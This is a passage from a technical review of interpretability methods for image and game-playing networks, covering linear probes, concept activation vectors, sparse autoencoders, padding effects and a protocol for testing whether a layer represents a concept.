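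SAEs have had mixed results in other game-playing networks. Taufeeque and colleagues list them among the methods that didn't work for the Sokoban network. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained SAEs on a network that performs a simple task and found some interpretable entries, but also many that never activate. For language models trained on chess and Othello games, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues proposed scoring SAEs against features that the games define. Heist would allow the same kind of test because the game records which object lies on each square. A researcher could count how often each entry is active at blue keys, green keys, red keys and gems.

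### Edits outside the normal range

The evidence that single SAE entries serve several objects comes from edits that set an entry to a chosen value at one position. Most successful edits needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activation. The thesis warns that such edits explore the structure of the weights and don't reproduce the network's normal behavior.

A large edit can make an entry that represents one feature look as if it represents several. Suppose an entry detects blue keys and normally reaches 2. Its direction overlaps slightly with the one the next layer uses for green keys, so it adds 0.2 times its value to the green reading. If the next layer responds only to green readings of at least 1, the normal contribution of 0.4 has no effect. Setting the entry to 10 adds 2 to the green reading, and the player may now head for the edited square as if it held a green key.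 The entry seems to mean "blue" at normal values and "green" at large ones because the edit has raised interference that would normally stay below the threshold.

The 2024 Sokoban study ran into a related problem. When Taufeeque and colleagues added a fixed multiple of a probe's weights to the activations, the player began to move at random. They switched to the smallest change that brings the probe's output up to a chosen level α:

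h′ = h + (v/‖v‖²) · max(0, α − v·h)

where v contains the probe's weights. With v = (1, 1), h = (0.2, 0.1) and α = 1, the output is 0.3, so the edit adds 0.35 to each value. If the output is already high enough, the edit changes nothing. This keeps edits small, but the result can still be a combination of values that never occurs in the game. Replacing a map with one from another level, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels, at least uses values that the network itself produced, although they may not fit the rest of the layer.

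### Separating the three explanations

Redundancy, magnitude coding and superposition can all spread an object over many channels, and a network may combine them. With two channels, blue and green keys might give these changes in the position vector:

| Arrangement | Blue key | Green key |
|---|---|---|
| Separate directions, no redundancy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Magnitude coding in one channel | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
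| Magnitude coding with a redundant copy | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Overlapping directions | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

To find out which arrangement a network uses, a researcher could take the position vector at a key and subtract the vector at the same position in the same frame without the key. Under magnitude coding, the differences for blue and green keys vary only in length, so their cosine similarity is 1. In the last row it is 0.6. The four-version frames from the T-shaped maze suit this comparison well, as long as it uses the vectors at and around the object and not the channel averages.

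A cosine similarity below 1 would be evidence against pure magnitude coding, but it wouldn't show superposition. Superposition would require more than 32 recoverable features in the layer's 32 channels. The features could include walls, locks, planned moves and the stage of the game, as well as the objects.

Testing for redundancy requires a separate experiment, in which the researcher removes each of the 32 channels in turn and retrains a decoder to read the object from the rest. If the encoding is redundant, the decoder should lose little accuracy whichever channel is missing. The third row of the table is a redundant case because either channel alone is enough to tell the keys apart, whereas in the second row only one channel distinguishes them.

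Another way to test for magnitude coding would be to gradually fade a red key into the background. If blue, green and red keys have levels 1, 2 and 3 along one direction and the activation falls smoothly, the network should treat the fading key first as green and then as blue. If red has its own direction, the activation along that direction should get weaker.

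## What probes of trained image networks have found

Detailed probe studies of image classifiers take a lot of work because people have to label the photographs by hand. Several of the most informative studies predate 2025 and cover older networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. Their results depend heavily on whether the probe's input was single position vectors, the flattened block or pooled activations.

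### One set of weights for every position

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) probed the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. They used a dataset of over 60,000 images, with outlines for 682 concepts ranging from colours to animals and their parts. For each concept, they trained one set of channel weights and applied it at every position.

They first reduced each channel to an on/off value. A channel counts as on where its activation is among its highest 0.5% over all images and positions. If T_k is this cut-off for channel k, the probe computes

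s(i, j) = Σ_k w_k · [h_k(i, j) > T_k]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The concept counts as present wherever s is positive. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2, −1 and −1.5 for three channels and zero for the rest. A position where channels 1 and 2 are on scores 1 and counts as dog. If channel 3 is on as well, the score is −0.5 and the position doesn't count.

On average, only about 1.3 of the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer are on at a position. Where none are on, the probe's score is zero, so it misses any feature that raises many channels only slightly. A crowded layer might store some features this way.

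Fong and Vedaldi compared each probe with the single channel that best matched the concept on the training images. They scored both on new images, using the overlap measure that Mu and Andreas later used. Combining channels raised this score two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them. They also trained pooled probes, which use channel averages to detect whether a concept occurs anywhere in the image. For AlexNet, the table shows how often the combination did at least as well as the best single channel.

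| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the concept's area | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detect it from channel averages | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A combination of channels can match the best single channel by giving every other channel a weight of zero, so the cases where it did worse are training failures. Most of these cases involved small objects or few examples. In the last layer, the pooled probe did worse than a single channel for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training images.

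Most concepts needed several channels. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights in the last layer, the overlap score peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Concepts also shared channels. In the first layer, about 15% of channels were the best match for at least 20 concepts each. Some of this sharing is inevitable, because 682 concepts divided among 64 channels averages 10.7 per channel. A concept's best match may also be a poor one. Other sharing has an obvious reason, as with one channel in the last layer that responded to sheep, horses and cows and seemed to detect the torso of a farm animal.

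These results could occur without packing. A rotation would also spread each concept over several channels, and "dog" may need several channels because each responds to a different view of a dog. The probes did cover more concepts than the last layer has channels, which is the kind of evidence needed to show packing. But many of the concepts are related, and the study doesn't include a count of how many the probes recovered well.

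The learned weights also differed between the two tasks. The weights for "dog" were most similar to those for "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73) in the probes that marked areas, but to those for "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) in the pooled probes. In the pooled probes, the weights for "bedroom" were closest to those for "headboard" (0.90). An image-level label doesn't separate a concept from things that appear alongside it, so pooled probes for "dog" and "muzzle" are trained on nearly the same pictures.

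*Net2Vec* remained a standard baseline. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compared its method with both the original and a version limited to 16 channels.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method that needs only example images of a concept, which avoids the laborious task of outlining objects. To build a concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, a researcher collects striped images and random images, flattens a layer's block of activations for each image into a vector, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector v.

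The researcher can then test whether stripes matter to a class such as "zebra". For each zebra image, the test computes

S = ∇g(a) · v

where a is the flattened block, g is the zebra score that the later layers compute from it, and ∇g contains the score's sensitivity to each number in a. If S is positive, a small step along v raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra images with a positive S, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. It ignores the size of the effect, and a tiny increase in every image gives a score of 1.

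Vectors with no meaning typically score about 0.5. Researchers therefore train many concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same concept, each against a different set of random images, and compare their scores with those of CAVs that separate one random set from another. The test doesn't work in a layer followed only by linear steps, because the gradient is the same for every image and each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1.

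In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested what these vectors represent. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and small networks trained on Elements, an artificial dataset of images with four shapes that vary in colour and texture.

To test for location, they trained CAVs on Elements images with the concept only on the left or only on the right. For photographs, they greyed out either the middle or the edges. They then arranged each CAV as a grid again and calculated the length of its part at each position:

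N(i, j) = √(Σ_k v_k(i, j)²)

These lengths were large where the concept appeared in the training images and close to zero elsewhere. When the concept could appear anywhere, the lengths were uniform only when averaged over many CAVs. Individual CAVs for stripes had uneven patterns that changed with the choice of random images. The network was the same each time, so these patterns can't describe how it stores stripes. A flattened block from this late layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers, so with a modest set of images, chance determines many of the CAV's weights.

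A flattened probe would learn a CAV that responds only to stripes on the left even if the network's channels had the same meaning everywhere, so such a CAV isn't evidence that their meaning changes with location. But TCAV scores can show whether later layers treat locations differently. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while CAVs for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. The later layers had learned to distinguish stripes on the left from stripes on the right, as the task required.

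### Probes for concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues also trained networks on three versions of Elements and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle". When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, but triangles could have other colours too, the CAVs showed a small positive similarity. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

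In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is not part of that class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. They think it unlikely that the network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But a network that treated red as evidence for a triangle would also classify these images correctly, because every red shape in them is a triangle. Testing the network on red squares would distinguish the two explanations.

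Concept activation vectors (CAVs) for different colours pointed in partly opposite directions. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network's representation of "red" also includes "not green" and "not blue". They distinguish this from superposition because the network had more channels than features and the features were not sparse.

The probe's own training images could produce the same result. All four shapes in each "red" example were red, while the random images had mixed colours. Suppose a network counts red, green and blue shapes along three perpendicular directions. The red examples then average (4, 0, 0) and the random images (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), so the difference points along (2, −1, −1). For blue, it points along (−1, −1, 2). The cosine similarity of the two differences is

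(−2 + 1 − 2) / 6 = −0.5

although the network's own directions have a similarity of zero. With six colours the same calculation gives −0.2, and the negative similarities were indeed weaker in the version of Elements with six colours.

The choice of negative examples caused a similar problem in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as negatives, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But with these negatives, CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because both were trained against the same negatives.

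### The same concept in different layers

A direction found in one layer generally has no exact counterpart in the next. Adding 0.5 to a channel before a ReLU raises the output by 0.5 if the channel's value was 1, but has no effect if it was −1. Adding a fixed vector after the ReLU cannot reproduce both results. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match for every input is possible only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that is periodic along the CAV.

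To see how much this matters in practice, they measured how well the layers agreed about a concept's influence on a class:

A = |2q − 1|

where q is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the random level. If six of eight layers are above it, q is 0.75 and A is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so the layers usually agreed. But 23% of the cases in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less.

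In ResNet-50, probes for stripes were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested, but stripes had a positive influence on the "tiger" and "leopard" scores only in the latest of these layers. In earlier layers, the class scores seemed insensitive to the directions the probes found.

### Location that survives pooling

Averaging each channel over the grid discards where it was active but preserves which channels were active. If one channel responds only to objects on the left and another only to objects on the right, their averages still show which side an object is on.

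Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, showed that a network can learn channels that encode position. They placed small photographs on a black canvas, in one cell of a 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 grid, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell. The last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and the channel with the highest average gave the network's answer. Accuracy was 100% for all three grids. When they randomly shuffled the averages before a final linear layer, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4%.

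Shuffling did less damage to object recognition, where accuracy fell from about 82% to between 70% and 74%. Islam and colleagues conclude that channel order matters for encoding location but largely not for encoding object identity. But these networks were trained with the shuffling in place, so they could have learned a code that survives it, such as a different overall activation level for each class. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary classifier stores object identity without relying much on channel order.

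Islam and colleagues took networks already trained to classify images or to label every pixel, froze their weights, and trained only a weighted sum of channels followed by averaging across positions. Both steps are linear, so this is equivalent to a linear probe on the pooled activation. The probe could decode a small picture's location on a black canvas from both kinds of network, although neither had been trained to report it. Such images make location unusually easy to detect, so the probe might do less well on ordinary photographs.

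One experiment tested whether a network that labels every pixel in street scenes relies on channels that encode position. It ranked the network's 2,048 channels by how much each channel's average differed between an image and its mirror image. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the network's score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while setting 500 random channels to zero lowered it to 70.5%. The ranking favours channels with large activations, which may matter more for other reasons, so random channels with similar activations would have been a fairer control. A second test, which removed channels specific to one side of the image, partly avoids this problem. Removing the ten channels most specific to the left lowered the score on the left half by 0.6 points, while removing the ten most specific to the right lowered it by 0.08 points.

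These channels can make a pooled probe's score misleading. If all the training photographs with ears have them on the left, the probe can score well by detecting objects on the left, without any information about ears.

### Padding and probes at new locations

Zero padding at the border of the grid can change a channel's values even when the image is blank. Suppose a 3×3 filter has nine weights of 0.1 and reads a channel that is 1 everywhere. Its output is 0.9 in the middle of the grid, 0.6 along an edge and 0.4 in a corner.

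Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced this effect through a traffic-light detector. For a blank input, the first layer's average map was uniform, and the next differed only along a one-cell border. This strip widened with depth and produced lines well inside the grid. One clearly visible traffic light fell on such a line and got a detection score of 7%, but the network detected it easily when they shifted the image up or down. Padding with repeated border values instead of zeros removed the blind spot.

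Padding can also be uneven. In ResNets given images of the usual width, 224 pixels, the layers that halve the grid use the padding zeros only on the left and top. Alsallakh and colleagues avoided this by training five classifiers on images of 225 × 225 pixels, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that 1–3% of networks' complexity is used to detect the border.

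Border effects can shift a shared probe's readings or change how the channels respond to a feature. Suppose an ear raises the probe's reading from 0 to 1 in the middle of the grid, and the threshold is 0.5. If padding lowers every reading near the top edge by 0.6, an ear there reads 0.4 and the probe misses it. If padding raises the readings by 0.6, the probe reports an ear at every empty position there. In both cases an ear still adds 1, so a separate threshold for the border fixes the error. If the channels near the border respond to ears differently, no threshold helps, because the probe's weights are also wrong there.

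### Linear classifiers on sparse codes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might make a concept easier to read by separating it from other features. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, using the final layer of a ResNet and two transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP. They trained SAEs with eight entries per input dimension on one vector per image, rather than one per position. They then fitted linear classifiers for the ImageNet classes to the original vectors and to the SAE codes. The table shows accuracy with the original vectors, then with the codes.

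| Test images | ResNet | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.1% → 78.3% | 83.2% → 83.8% | 79.7% → 81.9% |
| New photographs | 68.6% → 66.4% | 75.0% → 75.5% | 70.2% → 72.5% |
| Sketches | 28.8% → 25.4% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 53.5% → 53.8% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 5.0% → 2.6% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 27.3% → 23.2% | 75.2% → 66.3% | 57.5% → 55.8% |

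The codes helped the transformers on most of the datasets but hurt the ResNet on all five. Olson and colleagues suggest that the ResNet's representation is less general because it was trained only on ImageNet. Another, simpler reason to expect no gain is that an ImageNet ResNet learns its final vector together with a linear classifier for the same classes, so the class information is already in the form a linear probe needs. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original vectors.

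In a supplement, Olson and colleagues report that skipping the SAE's activation function improved classification for the sparsest SAEs. Without that function, the code is a linear transformation of the original vector, so it contains nothing that a linear classifier couldn't already use in that vector. The sparsest codes had therefore lost information about the classes. Since the SAEs took one vector per image as input, the results don't show whether sparse codes help with local features at single positions.

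### When a whole layer scores below one of its channels

In the game Heist, the player collects keys in a fixed order. The thesis on the Heist network describes linear probes trained to identify the current target and the direction of the next move.

| Probe for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
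| Direction of next move | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The table suggests that the network identifies the target in its second layer and computes the direction later. Single channels in conv1a could already detect particular objects with over 90% accuracy. Five did this for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem. According to the thesis, these signals stay in separate channels until the network combines them in conv2a.

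A linear probe can combine channels itself, so it doesn't need the network to do so. The blue key stays in the maze only while it is the current target, so a channel that detects it also indicates whether it is the target. If the four targets are equally common, a probe that predicts "blue" when this channel is on and "green" otherwise would be right 50% of the time if the channel made no errors, and at least 40% of the time if the channel was wrong in 10% of cases. The probe on the whole layer scored 20.0%, so it probably failed to learn a solution that was available. Overfitting is one possible cause. The two measurements may also have used different examples or scoring. Either way, the jump from 20.0% to 96.6% probably overstates how much information about the target first becomes readable in conv2a.

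### A protocol for one concept

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the 14×14×512 layer represents floppy ears, and has 4,000 photographs, half of which contain an ear that covers two positions. Each step below checks for a different way the answer could be wrong.

1. Outline every ear and label the positions it covers, leaving out cells that are only partly ear. This gives 4,000 positive positions and avoids the false labels that come from marking whole photographs. Then shift all the labels by one cell in each direction and retrain. If accuracy improves, the channel maps are displaced relative to the image, as in the Sokoban network.

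2. Train one set of 512 weights for all positions on 3,000 photographs, and test it on the other 1,000. Splitting by photograph keeps neighbouring positions, which share most of their input, from appearing in both sets. Report misses and false alarms separately. If the probe does worse than the best single channel, its training has failed. If both do poorly, try a nonlinear probe at each position, since a weighted sum may be unable to separate the feature.

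3. Train the probe again using only the left half of the grid and test it on the right, leaving out a few columns in the middle. Test the border separately. If the probe makes more errors but still gives ears higher scores than other positions in the same region, it only needs a different threshold there. If ears no longer score higher, the channels may respond differently in that region. Shifting the same photographs by 16 or 32 pixels rules out differences between the animals on the two sides.

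4. Divide the test positions into ears with fur, ears without fur, fur without ears, and neither. A probe that has only learned to detect fur will miss the ears without it and give false alarms on a cat's back.

5. Train pooled probes on the average and the maximum of each channel, and compare them with the position probe's highest score in each photograph. If only the position probe works, pooling has hidden the feature, and the pooled result says little about whether the layer represents ears. If a pooled probe does better, it may be using the rest of the dog. Painting over the ear should then barely change its score.

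6. Give each photograph the ear labels of another photograph, retrain the position probe, and test it on new photographs with labels swapped in the same way. Because the swapped labels keep the usual locations of ears, a score above chance means that the probe can use location alone. A high score on the training photographs would show that it can memorise arbitrary labels. To find out how much was readable before the network learned anything, also train a probe with the correct labels on an untrained copy of the network.

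7. Test whether the network uses the information. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about a feature, and claims near the top require an intervention. Paint over an ear with matching fur, run the edited photograph through the network, and copy the position vectors from the changed area into the activations for the original photograph. This avoids relying on the probe's weights, which may not point along the feature's direction. The copied area has to include neighbouring positions that also respond to the ear. Measure how far the scores for floppy-eared breeds fall, and compare this with an equally large change elsewhere on the dog. If the two effects are similar, the probe may have found information that later layers don't use.
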